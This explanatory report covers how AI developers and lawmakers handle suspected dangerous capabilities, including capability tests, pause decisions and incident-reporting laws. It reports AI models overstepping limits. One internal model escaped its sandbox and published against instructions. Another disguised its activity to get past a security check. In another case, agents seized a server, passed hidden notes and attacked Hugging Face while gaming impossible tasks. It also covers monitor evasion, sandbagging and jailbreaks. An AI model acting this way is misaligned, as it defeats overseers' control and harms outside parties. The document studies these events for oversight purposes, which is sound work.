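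| Help available | Average score | Compared with internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 times |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 times |

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was within the acceptable range, and every participant made critical mistakes, but Anthropic still considered the result too close to rule out the danger.

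That caution was right, because the trial could show little. The averages for Opus 4 and the internet-only group each had a margin of error of 13 points. If both were off by that much in opposite directions, the true ratio could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 6.3. The upper threshold Anthropic had set was also impossible to reach, because the internet-only group scored 25% and even perfect plans would score only four times that. The trial therefore could not have shown that Opus 4 was dangerous by Anthropic's own measure, though it could fail to show that the model was safe.

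The other results were mixed. Opus 4 scored 0.83 on one long virology task, just above Anthropic's 0.8 threshold for counting the ability as present, and 0.72 on another. But it beat experts on only 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons. Anthropic's threshold was 27, and an older model had beaten them on 18. Deloitte's specialists questioned the model over three days and found substantially more risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but also errors that would have stopped many attackers. Some outside testers said that Opus 4 performed "qualitatively differently" from any model they had tested before. This was only an impression, but it was based on experience with earlier models, and several of the measurements supported it.

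Anthropic had no good evidence of how test scores translate into real attacks, partly because experts disagree about how much hands-on laboratory skill matters. Ho and Berg, of the research group Epoch AI, asked how the company had reached its decision from its test results. This lack of evidence would be a serious problem if Anthropic had claimed that Opus 4 was dangerous. It matters less under a rule that requires safeguards whenever the developer can't show that the model is safe.

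Anthropic released Opus 4 with the new protections. Separate AI models, called classifiers, checked requests and answers and blocked a narrow range of material, at first only about biological weapons. The company paid outsiders to look for ways around the classifiers and exempted some vetted customers. To prevent theft of the model's weights, it used more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data could leave its systems. Anthropic admitted that the classifiers would sometimes block harmless questions, and said it might remove the protections if it later found that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

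Anthropic does not appear to have published a finding on whether the earlier model had the dangerous capability that the company could not rule out, so nobody outside Anthropic can say whether its best-known precaution was necessary. When it released Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic had moved on to tests meant to rule out the next level, ASL-4. A company that has built the safeguards and is about to release a better model has little reason to pay for a study of the old one.

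The standard also left Anthropic a lot of discretion. Claude Sonnet 4, released alongside Opus 4, scored 0.55 and 0.635 on the two virology tasks, within the 0.5 to 0.8 range where Anthropic's rules called for additional evaluation. The trial group given Sonnet 4 had also used an earlier version that was probably less capable. Anthropic still ruled out the danger, because people had gained less from Sonnet 4 and Deloitte's specialists found it similar to Sonnet 3.7. That decision was probably correct, but a less careful company could have used the same discretion to clear Opus 4 by pointing out that its result of 2.53 was below 2.8.

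### ChatGPT agent

On 17 July 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and run code for its user. The company treated it as having High capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) acknowledges that the company had no "definitive evidence" that the model could do this. OpenAI argued that its earlier models were already close to the threshold, and that several seemingly minor improvements could together carry a model over it. This is a sensible answer to the frog-boiling problem that METR's Chris Painter later described, because it stops a developer from comparing each model only with the one before.

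The agent's test results were about as mixed as those of Opus 4:

- It did no better than earlier models at solving problems in virology experiments, although all of them beat the average human score.
- It was the best of OpenAI's models at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, but it scored below the median expert.
- It answered four of ten extremely hard biology questions that depended on searching the literature. OpenAI's earlier o3 model averaged 1.5.
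- Seven experts who used it for three to five hours each thought it could reduce days of research to minutes, especially for people with laboratory experience. They also found errors that could set a semi-experienced person back by months.

Tests by the biosecurity group SecureBio may have understated the agent's abilities. Partway through, the agent stopped working through long series of steps and began answering after about 15 seconds of reasoning, and its scores fell below o3's. More importantly, the threshold is about novices, but none of the listed tests measured how far novices could get with the agent.

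OpenAI trained the agent to refuse dangerous requests and had automated systems flag suspicious ones for experts to review. Boaz Barak of OpenAI said nobody could be sure that the model would enable a novice to do severe harm, but that releasing it without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible" (Fortune, 2025). *Risky Business*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, recommended OpenAI's decision as an example for other developers.

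The AI Lab Watch post *ChatGPT Agent* is more critical. It points out that the agent performed much like o3 on OpenAI's tests, and it calls the company's security standard too vague for outsiders to check whether OpenAI had met it. The similarity to o3 is a weak objection, because if abilities rise gradually, the model that crosses a threshold will usually be much like its predecessor. The complaint about security is stronger, because a precaution that nobody can check may offer no protection.

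When OpenAI released its next major model, GPT-5, the following month, it treated the reasoning version as High too and repeated almost word for word that it lacked definitive evidence. The safeguards had become routine, which was reasonable if the new model was at least as capable as ChatGPT agent. But GPT-5 did not settle whether ChatGPT agent had crossed the threshold, and OpenAI was still acting on the same doubt.

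### Astra

The Astra decision was separate from OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, in which Astra was not involved. Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in its research systems wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, including some training for Astra. This pause would have made sense even if nobody had tested Astra's hacking abilities, because the attack had exposed weak containment.

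OpenAI's doubts about Astra itself came from tests in early August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 August | OpenAI concludes at night that it cannot rule out the Critical level in cybersecurity |
| 7 August | It announces this and pauses Astra work that lacks stronger controls |
| 18 August | It discloses the two-week training pause and says that its largest planned training run is still on hold |
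| 28 August | It restarts the large run under new safety and security requirements |
| 1 September | It confirms that Astra is at the Critical level |
| 3 September | It releases the model as GPT-6 Astra |

On 7 August, OpenAI promised better isolation for tests, tighter limits on network access, stronger protection for Astra's weights, and monitoring of all uses of the model as an agent. It also planned to have government agencies and safety organisations test the model. A White House official told Axios that the company had informed the administration voluntarily. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading developer had committed to slowing one of its models over cyber risk.

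OpenAI's framework requires it to halt further development of a Critical model until it has specified good enough safeguards. The company paused only the Astra work that did not meet its new controls and let the rest continue. Those controls were arguably the ones the framework required, but OpenAI alone decided whether they were good enough. The pause was still substantial. On 18 August, a significant number of Astra and cybersecurity workloads were on hold pending upgrades, and OpenAI was moving safety research to the new systems first. On 1 September, it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

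### Was the Critical finding right?

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence behind the final decision. Astra scored 100% on a benchmark that tests whether models can exploit known software flaws. Because the model might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new version of the benchmark from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. Astra scored 39.0% on this version, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, but during the test it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. When experts then directed it at a hardened browser and operating system, it found new flaws in both and combined them into working attacks.

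The security company Irregular tested Astra for OpenAI and reached a more moderate conclusion. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and found several previously unknown flaws in widely used products. But the model solved none in the hardest group, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets".

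That casts some doubt on OpenAI's finding, because its definition of Critical refers to many hardened systems. One browser and one operating system may not count as many, and Irregular may use "fully hardened" more strictly than OpenAI uses "hardened". A reasonable person could have concluded from the September evidence that Astra was just below the threshold. OpenAI was right not to wait for this disagreement to end, because a model that can break into a well-protected browser needs strong safeguards whatever its official level.

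Later evidence supported the company. On 1 December, the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported tests on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that the newer model succeeded 12 times out of 12, and that its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing.

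The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start. A real attack through the public version would be much harder. Switching off the safeguards was still the right way to test against OpenAI's threshold, which concerns what a model can do with suitable tools and access. The missing defenders and the setup error are better reasons for doubt. The result strongly supports the Critical rating, but it doesn't quite prove that Astra could defeat a well-defended company.

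### Thirty minutes to show that an alarm is false

The 30-minute rule from August applies similar reasoning to single events during training and testing. After a highest-priority alert, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively that the alert is false. A team that is 90% sure the alert is false should therefore still pause.

The 30 minutes start only after the alert, which OpenAI aims to issue within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting something worrying. Up to an hour could therefore pass before anybody stops the model. That would have been soon enough to interrupt even the fastest attack in the UK institute's test, if the monitors had detected it near the start, but too late to stop an agent that needed only ten minutes to steal a password.

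The monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, though this varies a lot between kinds of work. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not bill customers for it. On 7 August, the company extended the monitoring from training and tests to every use of Astra with tools. The released version has a similar system that can stop suspicious activity automatically.

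False alarms only stop a task and take up some staff time. Missed alerts are a bigger worry, because staff have no alarm to investigate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its chain of thought, the visible reasoning that the monitors read, and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When OpenAI's researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded at sabotage tasks. When instructed to do badly on tests, it could do so without being caught. OpenAI also found that Astra generally respected restrictions better than Sol.

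### Needless or too short?

Days before OpenAI disclosed a pause, Anthropic said that its most capable models would not require one if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*. Both companies could be right, because a developer that already has adequate controls has less reason to pause than one that is still building them. But Anthropic's argument depends on the safeguards working in practice, and its models had gained unauthorised access to other systems during tests after staff accidentally left them connected to the internet.

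Others doubted that developers would stop for long enough. Andrew Freedman of Fathom, an AI safety nonprofit, considered OpenAI's effort legitimate, but told Axios that how long such efforts last would depend on market pressure and on how hard it is to verify a model's alignment. SmarterX reports that more than 1,300 employees of AI companies had signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) describes the statement as a call for coordination between countries, which no company can achieve by pausing alone. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also said that companies and countries needed ways to coordinate.

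Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, welcomed the pause and argued that developers should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards rather than count days. OpenAI released Astra four weeks after its first doubts. That seems to have been enough time to move much of its work onto more secure systems, which engineers can check one at a time, but it seems less likely to have been enough to learn how Astra would behave.

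OpenAI built a test, inspired by the Hugging Face attack, in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing its assigned task. Sol tried to do so in 56% of the tests and Astra in none. But the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), published on 28 September, reports that Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than Sol in simulated cybersecurity exercises run before Astra's release. Both sets of tests ran without the usual cyber safeguards, so they show what the models attempt, not what a customer's copy would succeed in doing. On 9 September, OpenAI had added a warning to Astra's system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

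### Dangers the standard misses

Those tests gave conflicting results about how Astra tends to behave, but the Critical threshold depends on its capabilities. Two models with equal hacking skill would get the same rating even if one stayed within its instructions and the other attacked strangers' computers. OpenAI considered Astra's behaviour before release, but it had no separate threshold at which doubts about that behaviour would trigger a pause. The standard helps even less with a danger that is not on the list, such as the flattery in GPT-4o.

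Within its limits, the standard works well. Anthropic and OpenAI put expensive safeguards in place while they were still unsure, and they did not have to withhold the model from the public permanently in any of the three cases. OpenAI also limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first and planned to give defenders wider access later. This reduced the harm that would result if OpenAI had overestimated or underestimated the danger.

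The standard could become less useful as models improve. If a model can hide an ability without detection, tests can never completely rule that ability out, and every new model will meet the standard. Keeping the safeguards on all of them may be sensible, but a developer could no longer use the standard to decide when to stop and look again. OpenAI has almost reached that point in cybersecurity. Critical is the highest level in its framework, so a model far better at hacking than Astra would cross no further threshold. To trigger another review, OpenAI would need a level above Critical or a rule based on how much a model has improved since the last one it examined.

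## What do AI safety laws require once a developer suspects a risk?

Anthropic and OpenAI chose to add safeguards to models they had doubts about. California, New York and the European Union now have laws that cover some of the same decisions. All three require developers to publish or submit safety plans and report serious incidents. Only the European rules set out a general duty to stop when a developer can't show that a model's risks are acceptable.

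California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) took effect in January 2026. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies much of it and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of their duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

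The EU's AI Act requires developers of models with "systemic risk" to test them, reduce systemic risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents without undue delay. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has systemic risk. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a code of practice published in July 2025, sets out one way to meet these duties. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta announced that month that it would not sign, but developers that don't sign must still comply with the Act by other means.

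| Rule | Trigger | Rung on the ladder of evidence | Required action |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, reassessment | "Reasonable grounds to believe" that something has materially undermined the case for accepting the model's risks | Can be as low as an unexplained observation | Assess the risks again and update the report on the model within a reasonable time |
| EU Code, incidents | The developer finds, or suspects "with reasonable likelihood", that its model led to a serious harm | Incident with an uncertain cause | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
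| SB 53 | "Discovering" a critical safety incident | Incident | Report within 15 days |
| RAISE Act | Determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or learning enough for a "reasonable belief" that it has | Incident that the developer may not have confirmed | Report within 72 hours |

Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

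California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, and New York up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Under the AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the AI Act's maximum is $600 million, which is 600 times California's maximum for one violation. A company that expects to lose far more than $1 million by delaying a release won't delay because of the California fine alone.

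### What California and New York want to know

Much of what the two states require applies whether or not a developer suspects a risk. A large developer must publish a safety framework and, by the time it releases a new model, a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. It must also send the state a summary of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months.

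Both laws define a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also come from the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user. The threshold therefore requires a specific, foreseeable risk of very large harm. It would not cover a chatbot whose flattery harmed thousands of people in separate incidents.

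Developers must report four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
2. A catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
4. A model uses "deceptive techniques" against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Behaviour in a test designed to produce such deception doesn't count.

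Only the rule on deception can apply before anyone has been harmed, and it applies only if the behaviour demonstrates the extra risk. California therefore doesn't require a developer to report a mere suspicion that its model is deceiving it.

New York's "reasonable belief" wording could greatly change when a developer has to report. Suppose engineers find signs in the logs that a model has dangerously tricked its monitoring system, and they need three weeks to confirm it. In California the developer could argue that it discovered the incident only on confirmation, and report 36 days after finding the signs. In New York the 72 hours might start the day the engineers found them. The New York rule is better, because a company can't gain time by investigating slowly.

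Neither law contains a general ban on releasing a dangerous model. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 forbade deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated amendments, which she signed in March 2026, and the final law omits that ban.

### Did OpenAI have to report the Hugging Face attack?

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that SB 53 did not require OpenAI to tell the state about the July 2026 attack, because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and it excludes the kind of safety evaluation that OpenAI was running.

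The conclusion is probably right, but the law's wording is less clear. The rule on deception doesn't require an injury, and it is the only rule with an exception for tests. The exception covers tests designed to make a model deceive its developer and defeat its controls. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking and hadn't asked the models to leave their test environment, so the exception may not apply. OpenAI could instead argue that exploiting a software flaw isn't a deceptive technique, or that breaking into one company doesn't demonstrate a greater risk of catastrophe. A court might accept either argument, but the state's right to hear about a model that escaped and attacked another company shouldn't depend on whether hacking counts as deception.

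California could fix this by removing the words "causing death or bodily injury" from the rule on loss of control. Developers would then report more harmless escapes, but a short report takes little work. The EU Code already requires developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, even if nobody is hurt, and makes no exception for tests. It is less certain that the European rules cover a test inside an American company's own systems.

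Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considers the law strong but has more work to do on the subject. When KQED's article appeared, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had publicly disclosed containment failures. Other companies may have had similar failures and not disclosed them. Without a duty to report, companies look safer if they hide their failures.

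### When a company's promise becomes law

SB 53's closest equivalent to a duty to pause is its requirement that large developers comply with their own frameworks. If a company commits in its framework to halt development at some threshold, it breaks the law by continuing past that point. But the company can change its framework and has 30 days after a material change to publish the new version and its reasons, so it could drop the commitment before explaining why.

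The law gives less protection to a promise that a company makes outside its framework, such as OpenAI's rule about pausing within 30 minutes of an alert. But it does ban materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, so a company that announces a rule it isn't following risks breaking the law.

In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking its own framework (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the High level in cybersecurity. The Midas Project said this level required safeguards against the model itself misbehaving, for instance by sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI didn't appear to have put them in place. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called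 the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. Its tests and experts had not found this ability in GPT-5.3-Codex.

OpenAI also acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI therefore couldn't prove the model lacked this ability. Under the "cannot rule out" standard, that doubt would have been a reason to apply the safeguards, as a similar doubt was when OpenAI released ChatGPT agent. With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI in effect asked for evidence that the model had the ability.

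Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it. The same approach would suit safety frameworks, because only the developer could have clarified the wording before release. But it might also lead companies to promise less, which SB 53 allows.

The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but would not confirm or deny an investigation. California's November lawsuit against OpenAI concerns the Hugging Face attack.

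### Europe's duty to stop

A developer that signs the EU Code first lists the systemic risks its model might pose. The list must include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation overlaps with the persuasion risk that OpenAI dropped from its own framework in 2025. The developer then works out how each harm could happen, tests the model, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. The testing must include open-ended work to find "unexpected behaviours", so a developer can't look only for dangers it has already named.

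Next, the developer decides whether the risks are acceptable, leaving a safety margin. The margin must allow for tests that miss some of what a model can do, for improvements after the test, and for people getting around the safeguards. It should also reflect how accurate similar assessments have been. A developer that has repeatedly underestimated its models should therefore leave a larger margin, though the Code doesn't specify how much larger.

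Under the Code, a developer may develop, release or use a model only if it has determined that the risks are acceptable, so the burden of proof falls on the developer. If the risks aren't acceptable, or if the developer can reasonably foresee that they soon won't be, it must fix the problem before proceeding. That can mean adding safeguards, restricting access or withdrawing a model already on sale, and then assessing the risks again. The Code also refers to the precautionary principle for risks that scientists don't yet have the data to assess completely.

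The weakness is that each developer defines acceptable risk for itself and then judges whether it has met its own definition. It must justify the definition and the judgment to the Commission's AI Office, which sees the framework without redactions. Under the AI Act, a panel of independent scientists can also alert the office when it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" across the EU. If the Commission then evaluates the model and finds a "serious and substantiated concern", it can ask the developer to reduce the risk. It can also ask a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Like the British law on unsafe ships, the Act requires less evidence to start an inspection than to impose a remedy.

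A developer may have to assess a model again if the model gains new tools or abilities, people start using it in new ways, or researchers discover that the original tests were unreliable. A near miss can also require a new assessment, even if it involved another developer's similar model. For example, if a model escaped at OpenAI, Google could have to re-examine a comparable model. If the developer is changing the model, it must finish the new assessment before releasing the change.

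The Code's deadlines for reporting an incident depend on the harm:

| What the model led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights law | 15 days |

The reporting period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. The harm must already have happened, but the developer need only suspect that its model caused it. If a user died after a chatbot encouraged them to stop taking their medication, the developer would not need proof that the chatbot was responsible. Under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which may reassure companies that worry about lawsuits.

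### Employees who raise concerns

SB 53 protects some employees who report a danger, but it offers little to those who are merely uneasy. An employee can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they have "reasonable cause to believe" that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can also report a violation of SB 53. If the company punishes them and they show that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same without the report.

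Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation. An employee using this channel needs only to believe "in good faith" that their information indicates such a danger. This requires less certainty than reporting to the authorities, but the danger must still be specific.

A tester who found GPT-4o "slightly off" could not have named a specific danger, and the harm from flattery wouldn't have met the definition of a catastrophic risk. The new protections also cover only employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents, which may not include people who judge a chatbot's personality.

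A developer could extend whistleblower protection through its own framework. If the framework required staff to investigate every concern that a tester recorded about catastrophic risk, ignoring one would violate SB 53. The tester could then report the violation without saying what disaster might follow. Employees outside the covered group could report it too, under California's general whistleblower law. A company might hesitate to adopt this requirement because each neglected concern could cost it up to $1 million.

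The RAISE Act has no section on whistleblowers. The EU Code covers a wider range of people. Its example of good practice is not to retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks that they reasonably believe to be true. The person needs information but doesn't have to identify a specific danger, so a record of strange outputs would be much safer to report than a feeling. The experts who led the Code's drafting still thought Europe's legal protections were too limited and asked the AI Office to open a dedicated channel for AI whistleblowers.

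### The order of 12 June 2026

The American government has also forced a developer to withdraw models without publishing its evidence. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of the national security concern. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for everyone.

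Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* notes that an American official confirmed the order. The evidence behind it is known mostly from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in the matter. The company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. It said they had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, in which Fable 5 was asked to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws. In a demonstration that Anthropic reviewed, the technique had turned up a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak.

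The government may have known more. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute, who wrote on 9 June that his team got malicious answers to single questions from Fable 5 within a few hours. After two more days, the team could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task. Nobody outside the government could tell whether this work had prompted the order. According to the Wall Street Journal, a jailbreak report from Amazon had alarmed the department.

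Anthropic objected that narrow jailbreaks exist for every safeguard in the industry, so the same standard would halt nearly all new releases. This is a good argument, because a weakness found in safe and dangerous models alike has a likelihood ratio close to 1. What people can do with the jailbreak is more informative, though, and Davies's result is more worrying than a model repairing code. The public evidence shows a gap in the safeguards and a plausible route to harm, which would justify an urgent investigation and perhaps limits on the riskiest uses. It seems too weak to justify withdrawing a product that, by Anthropic's count, reached hundreds of millions of people.

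The secrecy is harder to defend than the decision. When the Board of Trade detained a ship under the Act of 1876, it had to give the ship's master its reasons in writing and compensate the owner if it had acted without reasonable cause. Officials may need to keep the details of a jailbreak from the public, but they could have shared those details with the company that had to fix it.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, confirmed the change (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*), and access to Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic had added a classifier that blocks the technique that prompted the order "in over 99% of cases" (Poireault,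 2026, *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*). The order led Anthropic to build a safeguard in less than three weeks, but the company might have built it just as quickly if officials had shown it the problem and left the models running.

### Voluntary tests and bills in Congress

Ten days before the order, President Trump had signed an executive order setting up voluntary government tests of new models. According to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*, the government uses a classified benchmark to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government up to 30 days to assess a covered model before they share it with trusted partners. A model qualifies because of its capability, whether or not anyone suspects a particular risk. Because the benchmark is classified, a developer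 can't easily check for itself whether a model will qualify.

The executive order rules out a mandatory licence, but the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that companies now need one in practice. On 26 June, two weeks after the government acted against Anthropic, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. It got approval for a broad launch in July. The think tank, a critic of the administration, accepts that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and objects mainly to the lack of public rules. The administration reportedly finished its testing framework in early August but had not published it by mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that it was unclear which models the framework covered. Without the framework, outsiders can't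 tell what test result would lead officials to ask for a delay.

Congress could settle how much evidence the government needs to block a model. The Center for American Progress describes two recent bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to address some of these problems. It wants any power to restrict a model to be temporary and subject to mandatory disclosure and court review. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a process "grounded in technical facts". Neither proposal specifies how strong the evidence must be, which a judge reviewing an order would need to know. The AI Act's standard of "serious and substantiated concern" would be a reasonable starting point, since it requires officials to support their suspicion without making them wait for proof.

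## What warning signs came before serious incidents?

A standard such as "serious and substantiated concern" helps only if somebody has enough evidence to meet it before the harm happens. Four cases from 2025 and 2026 show what evidence people had. In three, AI models acted outside the limits their developers or testers had set. In the fourth, OpenAI became suspicious of a ChatGPT user.

### OpenAI's long-running model

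In May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. The company had designed the model to work by itself for very long periods, and a limited number of staff were using it under monitoring. Earlier models stopped and went back to the user when they reached the limits of a sandbox, the closed environment in which a model runs its code, but the new model often kept looking for a way out.

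OpenAI gives two examples. In the first, the model found a better way to train a small language model as part of a public contest. Its instructions were to post the result only to Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's rules told entrants to publish on GitHub, a public site for code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published the result on GitHub. In the second, the model tried to get other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security check stopped it, it disguised what it was doing and got past the check. It told the user openly that this was its purpose.

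OpenAI paused internal use because of these observations, which were specific and which other people could check. The harm was small, although the company could not undo it. Staff quickly closed the GitHub post, but other contestants had already seen it, and six later record-breaking entries cited it.

Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of sessions in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehavior than the old ones had, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model tried and failed to enter other employees' computing environments. OpenAI gave no date for the pause, but on 20 July it said that limited use had resumed several weeks earlier and that no serious circumvention had occurred since.

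The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz praised the pause but thought OpenAI had ended it without fixing the cause. In his view, the model would still try to get around its restrictions, and OpenAI was relying on monitors to catch it. OpenAI had also trained the model to remember its instructions better, which it says made the model follow them for longer. But the replay measured how many bad actions the safeguards caught, so it can't show how often the model would still attempt them. Mowshowitz also saw a possible earlier warning in OpenAI's statement that previous models "did not manage to find vulnerabilities" in the contest sandbox and gave up. If those models had been looking for vulnerabilities, OpenAI had a warning before it built a more persistent model.

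### The weeks before the Hugging Face attack

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* traces the July attack on Hugging Face back to the spring. Agents in OpenAI's research systems could reach an internal server that supplied them with software packages, and they began using it to leave each other notes and to get onto the internet.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | Who knew at the time | What OpenAI did |
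|---|---|---|---|
| 8–13 May | An agent with an impossible task tries to reach the internet through the server. Others start leaving notes there | Apparently nobody | Nothing |
| 26 May | Agents get onto the internet through the server | Around this time, an internal team sees an agent using the notes, and some forbidden internet access | It reports no response |
| 27 June | A security tool detects unusual scanning of the internal network | On-call staff, who trace it to a hacking test and find the notes | They advise that the test need not stop |
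| 5 July | After the server fails, staff find that agents have taken administrator control of it | Incident responders | It rebuilds the server and blocks the flaw |
| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | | |

By the early hours of 8 July, agents were back on the internet, and they soon found another way through the rebuilt server. Between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, used a new message board and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that nobody could solve in the intended way, and they were looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks agents discussed on the board.

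On 16 July Hugging Face announced that an intruder had broken into its systems. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer, to ask whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's own data. OpenAI began the investigation that led back to its own models only on 19 July, when agents set off an alarm inside its systems. California, however, says in its complaint that OpenAI learned from Hugging Face that it had lost control. According to OpenAI, its staff found stolen credentials on 20 July, and the two companies worked out together that they were investigating the same incident.

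Staff had specific evidence well before the attack. By 27 June, they knew that agents in a hacking test were communicating through a server not meant for that purpose and were using it to reach other parts of the network. By 5 July, they knew that agents had taken the server over. Staff treated this as an ordinary security flaw, which they fixed and reported to the vendor. But the agents were OpenAI's own, and two days later the company put them back into the same kind of test. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the agents' message board or understand how much the communication between agents mattered.

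The warning sign in late May was the least alarming but may have been the most valuable. OpenAI trained the agents that set up the July message board while agents could use the server in this way. Its later review of one training run found that unauthorised probing of computer systems became more common as the run went on, partly because the agents sometimes earned rewards for it. Stopping the runs in May to investigate might have kept the model from learning to do this.

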